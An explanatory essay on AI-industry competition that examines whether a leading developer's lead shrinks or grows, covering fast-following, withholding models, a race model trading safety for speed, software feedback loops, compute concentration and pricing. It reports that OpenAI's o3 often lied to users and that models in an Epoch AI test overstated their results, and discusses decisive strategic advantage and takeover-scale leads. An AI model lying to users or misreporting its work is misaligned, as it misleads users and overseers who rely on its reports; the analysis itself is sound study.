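Following also costs less than leading. Suppose a company spends $100 million on each of ten ideas, and one works. A competitor that learns which one worked can spend $100 million instead of $1 billion. Even a competitor that learns only that the problem has a solution can start with confidence. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Mowshowitz called R1 a pure "fast follow", a good model but well behind the frontier.

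Following costs less than leading, which helps explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot stay within months of the leaders. It doesn't fully explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep overtaking each other, because a company that only copies never gets in front. Those three also have comparable money, talent and computing power, and each has good ideas of its own. That balance doesn't depend on leaks, so it could survive complete secrecy, at least until one of the three could use a better model to do research faster than the others.

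Nearly all the other forces depend on the leading company losing people, publishing papers or releasing a product that others can use. They have been strong because leading companies sell their best work soon after finishing it. If a leader stopped doing that, its rivals would have much less to copy.

### Could a follower train its next model with the leader's?

The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned whether recursive self-improvement would protect a leader even then. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, and OpenAI puts GPT-8 on sale. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and have the best model without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, and Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown that this was legally or technically possible.

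Whitfill's argument is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement automatically locks in a lead. But it doesn't show that the follower would overtake, because OpenAI also has GPT-8 and had it first. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-8 internally for a month before selling it, and each company needs the same time to train a successor once it has GPT-8. OpenAI would then finish GPT-9 a month before its rival finishes its own successor. To overtake, the rival would need more computing power, better data or better ideas. The argument does show that selling the best model limits the lead in time to roughly the delay before release.

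So a leader that wanted a longer lead would delay releasing its best model. OpenAI could use GPT-8 only inside the company and sell a weaker general model, a specialised one, or finished products that GPT-8 had helped to make. It could also sell GPT-8 but limit how much each customer uses. If automated research needs thousands of copies running continuously, a limit too high for ordinary customers to notice could stop a rival from doing much research with it.

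Mowshowitz raised this possibility in the same August 2025 post. If a company had an exceptional coding and research model and could already raise money easily, he asked, "Why would you hand that tool to your competitors?" He said that selling Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, brought in revenue, raised the company's valuation and helped with recruitment, but also let rivals use it.

Secrecy is therefore expensive, particularly for a company that needs its customers' money to pay for the next model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain deals with this by holding back its best models for the first half of 2027 and releasing a smaller one in July, when its American competitors have almost matched what it had in January. The smaller model is far better than anything its rivals sell, and OpenBrain still keeps a stronger one for its own research. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in 2026, so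 this is at least practical, but withholding one model for some months is much easier than doing so for years while still having to cover costs.

A delay in public release matters more as research gets faster. In an August 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz described the case he fears most, in which each model trains the next and the time between generations shrinks from a month to a week. A one-month delay would then leave the public about four generations behind instead of one. This is why he opposes slowing AI down by postponing public releases, which might not slow the research at all and would widen the gap between what a company uses and what everyone else can see. He would rather restrict training runs and the computing power that companies can use on unreleased models.

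A leader that keeps everything in-house still has to guard against theft. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy an OpenBrain model in under two hours by taking small pieces from about 25 servers. The theft gives DeepCent a model it couldn't have trained, but DeepCent still progresses at only about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. If that is right, a single theft would help a follower for a while without making it the leader's equal, and the follower would have to keep stealing as the leader's models improved.

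### Is a close race dangerous in itself?

Sacks presented the close race as good news. Another objection to his argument is that, even if the race stays close, developers with rivals just behind them have a reason to be careless.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked this out with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice*. Each developer has a skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its speed is its skill minus s. The fastest developer wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other developer gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

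Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best developer is ahead of the second by Δ. To win, the second developer has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so it can get at most about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will cut corners to win if s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), which is the same as saying that s is larger than Δ/e. The leader knows this, and the safest choice that still keeps it in front is

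s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 lowers that chance to 60 percent. Adding rivals raises the risk here, because the top two developers are then usually closer together. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 with two developers and 1/6 with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent.

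Knowledge of the others' progress can also increase the danger. A leader that knows how close its rival is has more reason to cut safety by exactly the amount needed to stay ahead, and a follower that knows the gap can tell whether cutting its own safety would win the race. Public rankings such as the ECI give developers some of this knowledge.

The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The most important assumption is that there is a finishing line and that whoever crosses it first gets nearly everything. Sacks denies this. If he is right that nobody will pull ahead, the prize is smaller and companies have less reason to take risks to win it. But the danger remains if the people running the companies believe the winner will get nearly everything, even if they are wrong.

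Ordinary competition can also reward carelessness. Mowshowitz says R1 made DeepSeek look closer to the American companies than it was, partly because DeepSeek had skipped safety testing. He also doubts that customers will punish badly behaved models. He says OpenAI's o3 often lied to its users, but people used it anyway because it was the best reasoning model available. He thinks that customers value reliability and that this has helped Anthropic, but that they value ability more.

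In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Sacks called its results "concerning" and warned that America could lose the race to China. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that he used Kimi K3 to argue against having federal agencies approve new models before release. "The rest of the world won't play by our rules," he wrote. He may be right that approvals would slow American companies down. But his reasoning has the same form as the follower's in the race model, where a close rival creates pressure to take less care.

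Sacks gave a serious reply in his original post. The outcome he feared most was an alliance of corporate and state power, with AI companies helping the government censor people. Several strong private companies make that harder. He also quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects many groups of people and AI systems to keep one another in balance, so that no single AI can dominate. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model leaves this benefit out. It treats every safe victory as equally good for the world, but a careful developer that nobody could oppose might still do great harm.

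A company a month behind can restrain the leader only if a month's lead doesn't decide the contest, which is the point in dispute. Sacks's argument for balance also seems to apply mainly among American companies, since his complaint about Kimi K3 was that a Chinese company had come too close.

Mowshowitz thinks a single leader and a field of many competitors are both frightening outcomes. A single leader could move slowly and keep AI out of some decisions, but a small group of people would then hold enormous power. With many competitors, nobody could do either, and competition would push each of them to hand more and more decisions to AI. He suspects that people tend to fear whichever danger they understand best and overlook the other.

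He thinks an easy first step would be to exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they could talk to one another, test each other's models and make safety agreements. In the race model, this might lower e, because a developer that has tested its rival's system and trusts the agreement has less to fear from losing. With the lead still at 0.2, reducing e from 1 to 0.4 would cut the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 percent without removing any rivals.

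## When would a lead grow instead of shrink?

The median leading model holds the top ECI score for about seven weeks, and the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year. A follower that stays seven weeks behind is therefore about 2 points behind (7/52 × 15). If AI-run research made progress four times as fast and the follower still stayed seven weeks behind, it would be about 8 points behind. That is as large as the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

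But the lead in time may not stay at seven weeks. If the gap remained at 2 points while progress ran at 60 points a year, the follower would close it in less than two weeks.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that faster progress would favour the leader. He was replying to people who expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, with many projects sharing the gains. They concluded that nobody would get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world. Kokotajlo accepted their premise but still put the chance of such a lead at 30 percent or more.

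He argued from military history that at several points in the last 300 years, a great power with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have beaten the rest of the world combined. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be between about four months and three years, and technology projects often have leads of that size.

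No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, because technology leaked. England tried to keep its machines secret by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and would have to keep them for much less time. He expected research to speed up far more than leaks and spying would. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States.

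He also offered a simple model in which each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published discoveries, so to lead, a project only has to hoard more than its closest rival. His critics had assumed it would have to produce more than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally and provides 90 percent of their acceleration, the first car's lead grows only slightly in distance but shrinks a lot in seconds, because both cars cover nearly the same gap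 much faster.

How a lead changes depends on how much of the leader's acceleration comes from things rivals can't use, such as a model it keeps to itself. Better chips, published research and any model that rivals can buy speed up the rivals too. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

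His correction also leaves the lead in capability intact. A commenter asked whether power depends on how many ideas ahead a project is, regardless of how many months ahead that puts it. Kokotajlo replied that this might be the better way to model it. If so, when progress speeds up for both projects, the leader stays roughly as powerful relative to its rival as before, even though the rival is now only days behind.

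### The software feedback loop

The most likely source of private acceleration is AI that improves its own software, meaning everything except the hardware, such as training methods, data and the tools around a model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Forethought estimates that language-model software doubles in efficiency about every six months. A developer with more efficient software can run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the software again.

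Diminishing returns work against this loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. To see which force wins, let R be all the research done so far and S the efficiency of the software, with both starting at 1. Let r be the number of times S doubles when R doubles. In a simplified version with a fixed stock of chips,

S = R^r, and the pace of research is proportional to S.

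Each doubling of R then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but slows down if r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the research.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last. At 0.4, it takes 52 percent longer, and at 3.6, it takes about a sixth as long. Forethought gives about a 50 percent chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

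Suppose two developers both automate their research, with equal numbers of chips and no leaks between them. The follower passes through the same stages as the leader, seven weeks later. If r is above 1, the leader is always improving faster than the follower, so its lead in capability grows until physical limits slow progress. If r is below 1, both developers slow down and the gap in capability shrinks. So even complete automation of AI research doesn't guarantee that the leader pulls away.

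A common objection is that researchers test ideas by training models, which takes scarce computing power, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. Training a new leading model also takes about three months. Forethought accepts that both limits would slow progress, but replies that more efficient software reduces the computing power needed for each experiment and training run, so the same chips can handle more of them.

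That reply works best for ideas that researchers can test on small models. Some effects appear only in the largest models, and experiments at that scale may stay expensive because developers often use savings to train larger models. If they do, the developer with the most chips would have an advantage even over a rival with a slightly better model.

If better software alone isn't enough to accelerate AI progress, Forethought expects AI to help by designing better chips as well, and later by running robots that build chip factories. It puts the odds of acceleration at about 75 percent with software and chip design together, and about 90 percent once factories are included. But new chip designs take many months to reach data centres, and new factories take years. Both also depend on companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which sell to many customers. One developer would therefore find it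 harder to keep this acceleration to itself.

### How much AI research does AI do now?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact number may be inaccurate, but the increase is large.

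Even so, having AI lead a quarter of the work may not speed up research much. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A tenfold speed-up would require cutting the time for 90 percent of the work to zero. The work humans still have to do limits the overall speed, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

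The true speed-up is probably above 1.35, because people also use AI for the work they lead themselves. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, though the humans may have chosen less well than usual at the points Anthropic selected.

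AI does much worse when it has to carry out a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published. In the human method, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

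This was a demanding test because the models were compared with a human success, and human researchers also try many ideas that fail, which they rarely publish. However, a second study supports the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises two case studies in which AI agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

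The most useful experiment for judging whether a lead grows compares people using a newer model with people using an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

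Suppose a company had used Fable 5 internally for two months while its rivals had nothing better than Opus 4.6. If all research were like this task, the company would have gained about seven weeks of extra work. This estimate is optimistic because the task had a clear number to improve, and much of AI research doesn't. But it shows how a developer could turn a delay in public release into a longer lead. The advantage may also be growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities needed for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

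### Can a lead grow without self-improvement?

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models two economies competing once AI can do any job that a human can. One economy's lead could reinforce itself through ordinary economic growth. Sytsma calls the lead a decisive economic advantage if it grows this way until the follower can no longer catch up.

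Sytsma tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: the quality of their technology (x), how widely they deploy AI (z), and their hardware capacity (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means they are level and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. With y as the gap in income, the gaps change each year as follows:

dx/dt = φ − ax + β min(z, h)

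dz/dt = ξ − bz + ρx − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ − ch + μy

The letters a, b and c are catch-up rates, the speeds at which each gap would close by itself. (Sytsma writes them as negative numbers called λ.) The terms φ, ξ and ψ are temporary head starts. Four other numbers link the gaps:

- β is how much the leader's technology improves because it deploys more AI and learns from using it.
- ρ is how much better technology increases deployment.
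- μ is how much extra income goes into hardware.
- τ is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back.

If capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, and hardware isn't scarce, the income gap y equals x + z. If capital moves more slowly, the income gap grows later, but this doesn't affect whether the technology gap grows.

Self-improvement would make *a* negative, so a lead in technology would widen by itself, because the leader would use its better AI to improve AI faster than the follower could catch up. But Sytsma finds two ways the gaps can grow even when *a* is positive.

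The first is a cycle between deployment and quality. Companies and workers use the leader's AI more because it is better, and it gets better because the leader learns from that use. If hardware is plentiful, the gap grows when

βρ > ab.

Suppose both catch-up rates are 0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, less than 0.04, and the gap closes. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gap grows. At those values, a leader that starts with twice the follower's income, with the lead due equally to better technology and wider deployment, would have four times the follower's income after about seven years and 100 times after about 19 years.

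The second route runs through hardware. When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI until it has more chips and data centres. It spends some of its extra income on them, deploys more AI, learns from that use and earns still more. With fast-moving capital, Sytsma's condition for a growing gap works out as

μ(a + β) > ac.

With catch-up rates of 0.2 again and β at 0.3, μ has to be above 0.08 for the lead to grow. On Sytsma's scale, that means spending about 8 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, and he compares 10 percent to wartime mobilisation. If β is 1, a little over 3 percent is enough. A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader at first, but can later protect its lead if the follower is too poor to build as much.

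### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma simulated 4,000 cases with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let capital adjust either quickly or slowly, with 500 cases for each combination. He tracked the gaps over 20 simulated years.

In about 20 to 24 percent of cases, depending on the combination, the economies moved back towards equality. In about half of all cases, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the rest, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. A longer head start hardly changed how often gaps grew, but it made them larger. With fast-moving capital, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of cases that reached a 100-fold gap from 46 to 62 percent.

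Self-improvement was present in 1,942 (96 percent) of the 2,024 cases that reached a 100-fold gap. Spending on hardware produced another 80, and the cycle between deployment and quality produced only two on its own.

The 96 percent figure partly reflects how often Sytsma included self-improvement in the first place. He drew the technology feedback, which is −a in the equations above, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 cases should have had self-improvement from the start:

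| | Expected number of cases | Cases reaching a 100-fold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| No self-improvement | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

Five-eighths is also a generous share, because Forethought gave only even odds that software progress would accelerate at all, and in Sytsma's equation the acceleration must also outpace the follower's catching up. He derived the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that AI would make software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the extra speed would last as an advantage despite copying and leaks. How much of it would last is one of the main points of disagreement.

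The ranges for the other feedbacks matter too. Sytsma drew β and ρ from 0 to 1 because he had no evidence for narrower limits. At a β of 1, a leader that deployed AI 2.7 times as widely as the follower would multiply its relative technological quality by 2.7 every year, before any catching up, which seems very fast. By contrast, his ranges cap the product of the two catch-up rates at about 0.11 (0.30 × 0.36).

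Even at those highest catch-up rates, about 65 percent of random draws satisfy the first route's condition. The next table uses catch-up rates from the middle of the ranges without self-improvement, 0.15 for technology and 0.225 for deployment, and changes only the range for β and ρ:

| Range for β and ρ | Share of draws in which βρ > ab |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (Sytsma's choice) | 85% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 59% |
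| 0 to 0.2 | 1% |

So whether the condition is easy or nearly impossible to meet depends on a range that no data support. Sytsma's two cases out of 4,000 are compatible with the 85 percent because his simulations also include hardware, and most leaders in this cycle run short of it before the gap becomes extreme. The results show that these mechanisms can produce a lasting lead, but not how likely one is.

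Sytsma also tested what could stop the leader once it had five times the follower's income. Strong restrictions on its chips, its supply chains and its learning from deployment prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it.

### From economies to companies

Sytsma modelled blocs such as countries, with capital flows but no other trade between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same staff, buy from some of the same suppliers and sell to the same customers. Including these links would change the numbers in his equations, and some would also change the equations themselves.

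Catching up is much faster between companies. Sytsma's highest catch-up rate for technology, 0.30, means a follower closes half the gap in about 2.3 years. If a rival company can close half the gap in three months, the rate is about 2.8. At that rate, and with a catch-up rate of 0.2 for deployment, β and ρ would each have to be about 0.75 for the first route to work. So the staff moves, copying and shared suppliers that keep the current race close also make this kind of lead much harder to sustain.

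Learning from deployment may also be weak at present. Mantell and Stewart describe an Epoch AI test in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly and so far show little sign of learning from experience. Developers can still train new models on data from their products, so β probably isn't zero. But Dwarkesh Patel observes that user data has not yet produced a runaway winner, which suggests that β isn't close to 1 either.

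AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company can switch to a better model much faster than a country can reorganise its economy, so ρ could be high. A high ρ helps whichever developer has the best model, but a rival that overtakes it can gain that benefit immediately. Sytsma's equations don't allow for this because they don't include chance breakthroughs that could put the follower ahead. In practice, the company with the top ECI score has often changed.

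Shared suppliers could strengthen the second route. Chip production is limited in the short run, so when one developer buys chips, fewer are left for its rivals. Countries usually don't face the same problem with data centres, because one country can build its own even after another has done so. But a trailing company doesn't have to pay for chips out of its AI income. Google can use its advertising revenue, and OpenAI can raise money from investors.

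In Sytsma's equations, more chips improve the leader's AI only by allowing more deployment. But AI developers also use chips to train models and run experiments, so the second route is probably stronger for them than his equations suggest.

### Could two developers buy most of the computing power?

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects something close to the second route. In August 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. Developers usually measure computing power at this scale by the electricity it uses. By his figures, OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and both would have more than 5 by December.

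Dylan Patel expects the two companies to keep growing because they earn more from each chip than others do. Computing power cost about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Anthropic can spend the difference on training a better model and outbidding others for more chips. If the better model brings in more revenue, the cycle continues. Patel added that newer chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so a company that buys the newest ones has a larger share of computing power than of electricity.

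He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will take about 30 percent of the 2026 supply and 40 to 50 percent of the 2027 supply. If they took 45 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2028, they would gain about 67 of the 150 gigawatts added over the three years, or 44 percent. If their 2028 share rose to 75 percent, they would gain 84 gigawatts, or 56 percent. Newer chips count for more, which helps the forecast, but for it to hold, the two companies would still probably need well over half of the new supply in 2028.

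Dylan Patel wasn't sure they could get that much. He thought buying 70 to 80 percent of the new supply would push its price up sharply, and he questioned whether Google, Meta and Amazon would sell so much of their own. He also counts the computing power Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models as Anthropic's. That is reasonable for measuring who earns revenue from it, but Anthropic may not be free to use it for training.

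He also warned that companies earn less per megawatt when they keep their best models off the market for safety reasons or because of regulation. His examples included OpenAI's Astra, which was unreleased at the time. Secrecy can lengthen a lead in research, but it leaves a developer with less money for chips.

If the forecast is right, OpenAI and Anthropic would move away from the rest but stay close to each other, so no single developer would pull ahead. In Sytsma's terms, the two companies together would be the leader and everyone else the follower. The two could still compete with each other on price and ability, but fewer outsiders would be able to join them.

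### Do leaders or followers invest more?

The economies in Sytsma's model save a fixed share of their income, so a follower never chooses to invest more in response to being behind. Economists who study innovation races focus on that choice, and the results of their models depend on what the leader expects its rivals to do.

Suppose the leader earns $10 billion a year, the follower earns $1 billion, and the next model will bring its owner $12 billion. If the leader invents it, its income rises by only $2 billion, because the new model replaces a product that was already profitable. The follower would gain $11 billion. Jennifer Reinganum used this difference in a 1983 model in which nobody knows when the invention will come. The leader in her model has less reason to hurry because it earns well while it waits, so it invests less than its challenger. In a 1997 study of computer disk drive makers,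 Josh Lerner similarly found that companies behind the leader tended to innovate more.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 by considering what the leader would lose. Suppose competition would leave each company earning $4 billion if the follower invented the next model, while the leader would earn $12 billion if it invented the model first. Inventing first is then worth $8 billion to the leader but only $3 billion to the follower. The leader therefore has more reason to invest, because keeping its lead is worth more to it than sharing the market is to the follower.

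Leading AI developers seem closer to the second case, because their current income isn't safe. A company that expects a rival to pass it within a couple of months can't stop investing and live off its profits. The follower also has a strong reason to invest, since one good model could put it in front. This would explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep spending heavily no matter which is ahead. It also makes it less likely that one of them will extend its lead because the others stop trying.

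In some race models, a follower that falls far behind gives up, because it would have to spend a great deal for a small chance of winning. Something similar may already be happening with computing power. Dylan Patel expects SpaceX to lease much of its new capacity to Anthropic and OpenAI, because they can pay the most for it. Dwarkesh Patel sees this as what companies slightly further behind do when they can't earn as much from their own chips. Renting out chips may be a sensible business decision for a trailing company, but it also gives its rivals the computing power they need to get further ahead.

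## What can the leading developer charge?

The developer with the best model can charge more than its rivals, but usually far less than the model is worth to its users. When two products differ in quality, the most that the better one can cost is

leader's price = rival's price + extra value of the leader's model

Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer when the leader's model does it and $9 when the rival's model does it. Each developer spends $1 on computing power to do the task. If the rival charged $5, the leader could take every customer by charging just under $6. The rival would rather earn a little than nothing, so it cuts its price, and it can keep cutting down to its cost of $1. At that price, a customer gains $8 by buying from the rival. The leader has to offer at least the same gain, so it can charge at most $2 and earn $1 per task.

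If the rival's result is worth only $4, the customer keeps $3 by choosing the rival. The leader can then charge $7 and earn $6.

| Value with leader's model | Value with rival's model | Leader's price | Leader earns | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $9 | $2 | $1 | $8 |
| $10 | $4 | $7 | $6 | $3 |
| $100 | $99 | $2 | $1 | $98 |

The leader's income depends on the gap between its model and the rival's, not on how good the two models are. If the rival's work is worth $1 less than the leader's on both a $10 task and a $100 task, the leader earns no more on the $100 task. The price also depends on the rival's costs, so if the rival's cost of doing the $10 task fell to 20 cents, the leader could charge only $1.20, which is that cost plus the $1 gap.

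Customers pay very different amounts for the same difference in ability. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that OpenRouter customers in late 2025 paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine optimisation but only $0.17 for translation. Most use went to models well below the best available, so many customers apparently didn't think the extra ability was worth the price.

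A leader may therefore do better by charging a few customers a lot. Suppose 100 customers each have one task, which costs the leader $1 to perform, and a rival charges $1. The leader's model is worth $1 more than the rival's to 90 customers and $20 more to the other ten. At $2, the leader sells to everyone and makes a profit of $100. At $21, it sells to only ten customers but makes $200. This is one reason developers sell several models at different prices. The investor Tunguz cites data from Ramp, which handles business spending, showing that Claude Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of Anthropic's tokens and 11 percent of spending on Anthropic's models a month after its launch. It was then the most expensive model Anthropic sold to the public.

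### When is a small gap worth a lot?

Small differences in accuracy add up in long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such jobs, while one at 98 percent finishes 13 percent. If a finished job is worth $1,000, the better model is worth about $230 more per job attempted. The difference would be smaller if the models could correct their own mistakes, but a buyer of coding agents might still pay much more for a slightly better model.

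When firms compete for a prize that only one can win, a slightly better model can be worth the whole prize. If two trading firms look for the same mispriced share, the one whose model finds it first makes the profit, because the price moves before the other can buy. But if both firms buy the better model, neither has an advantage. A developer might therefore earn more by selling such a model to one firm than to all of them.

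Security is similar. If an attacker's model can find 100 flaws in a bank's software and the bank's own model finds 98, the other two may be enough for a break-in. A bank would pay a lot for a model that finds those two as well. But the developer may not be able to charge for such a lead for long. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In late June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, using about a third as many output tokens.

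Spending in 2026 fits the idea that customers pay for quality where mistakes are expensive. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 65 percent of spending through the gateway in May, but 70 to 80 percent of spending on high-stakes uses such as coding agents and back-office agents.

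### Why might customers leave?

In May 2026, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argued that developers would struggle to charge high prices because they can't lock customers in, as earlier technology companies often could. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and Uber and Booking.com become more useful to customers as more drivers and hotels join, and vice versa. A request to a language model doesn't become more useful because other people use the same model. The customer sends text and gets text back, so changing supplier can mean changing one line in a configuration file. Customers also keep the data they use to adapt a model to their own work.

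Open-weight models limit prices even when few people use them. In Garicano and Saa-Requejo's comparison, MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. If the leading developers quietly stopped competing and all raised their prices, many customers could still switch to a less capable but much cheaper model. The best open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months, so customers can also wait that long and get today's best capabilities at a much lower price.

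A cheaper rival limits what the leader can charge, but that limit can be far above the rival's own price. In the formula above, it equals the rival's price plus the extra value of the leader's model. Someone who paid $25 per million tokens for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, when MiniMax charged $1.15, presumably thought Opus's output was worth at least $23.85 more. This figure is approximate, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

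Garicano and Saa-Requejo also considered how a leader could escape this competition. Google beat Microsoft in search because more searches improved its results, which attracted more searches. They doubt that AI developers can repeat this, because the most useful data sits on customers' own servers and business contracts usually stop developers from training on it. Google's lead over Microsoft in search volume was also much larger than the leading developers' lead over open-weight models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo do think learning from use might work in some areas, such as coding, and they regard recursive self-improvement as the extreme case of it.

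### Why might customers stay?

Switching costs raise the price a leader can charge. Suppose changing supplier costs a customer the equivalent of $3 a task in time and mistakes. In the $10 and $9 example, the customer's current developer can then charge $5 instead of $2. If the rival overtakes it and the values are reversed, it can still charge $3, which is the rival's $1 price minus the $1 gap in value plus the $3 switching cost. A developer whose customers find it costly to switch can therefore keep earning after it loses the lead.

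Much of that cost may be lost know-how. A company that builds a product on Claude learns how to phrase instructions for it, where it tends to fail and how to test its work. Some of that knowledge may be useless with GPT. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this situation mathematically. A developer sets a fee and decides how many technical details and tools to publish. An application company adapts the developer's model, and what it learns makes adapting the same family of models cheaper the next time. When a competing developer arrives, the published material makes the competitor's model easier to adapt too.

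What the developer should do depends on how much the application company learns:

- If it learns little, keeping it would cost too much. The developer publishes everything to encourage use, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. Xu and colleagues call this *Harvest*.
- If it learns more, the developer still charges a high fee but publishes less, so that moving to the competitor is harder (*Defend*).
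- If it learns a lot, the developer lowers its fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and builds up experience with it. The developer earns the money back later (*Dominate*).

A developer can therefore charge a low price because it expects to keep its customers or because they are leaving, and outsiders can't tell which from the price. Xu and colleagues also find that a developer has more trouble keeping customers whose know-how carries over to other models. How much of that know-how carries over is probably the most important open question about switching costs.

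Switching models seems easy in coding. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, describes tools that let a programmer try a new model on existing code by changing one setting. He finds the leading models hard to tell apart except by subjective impressions.

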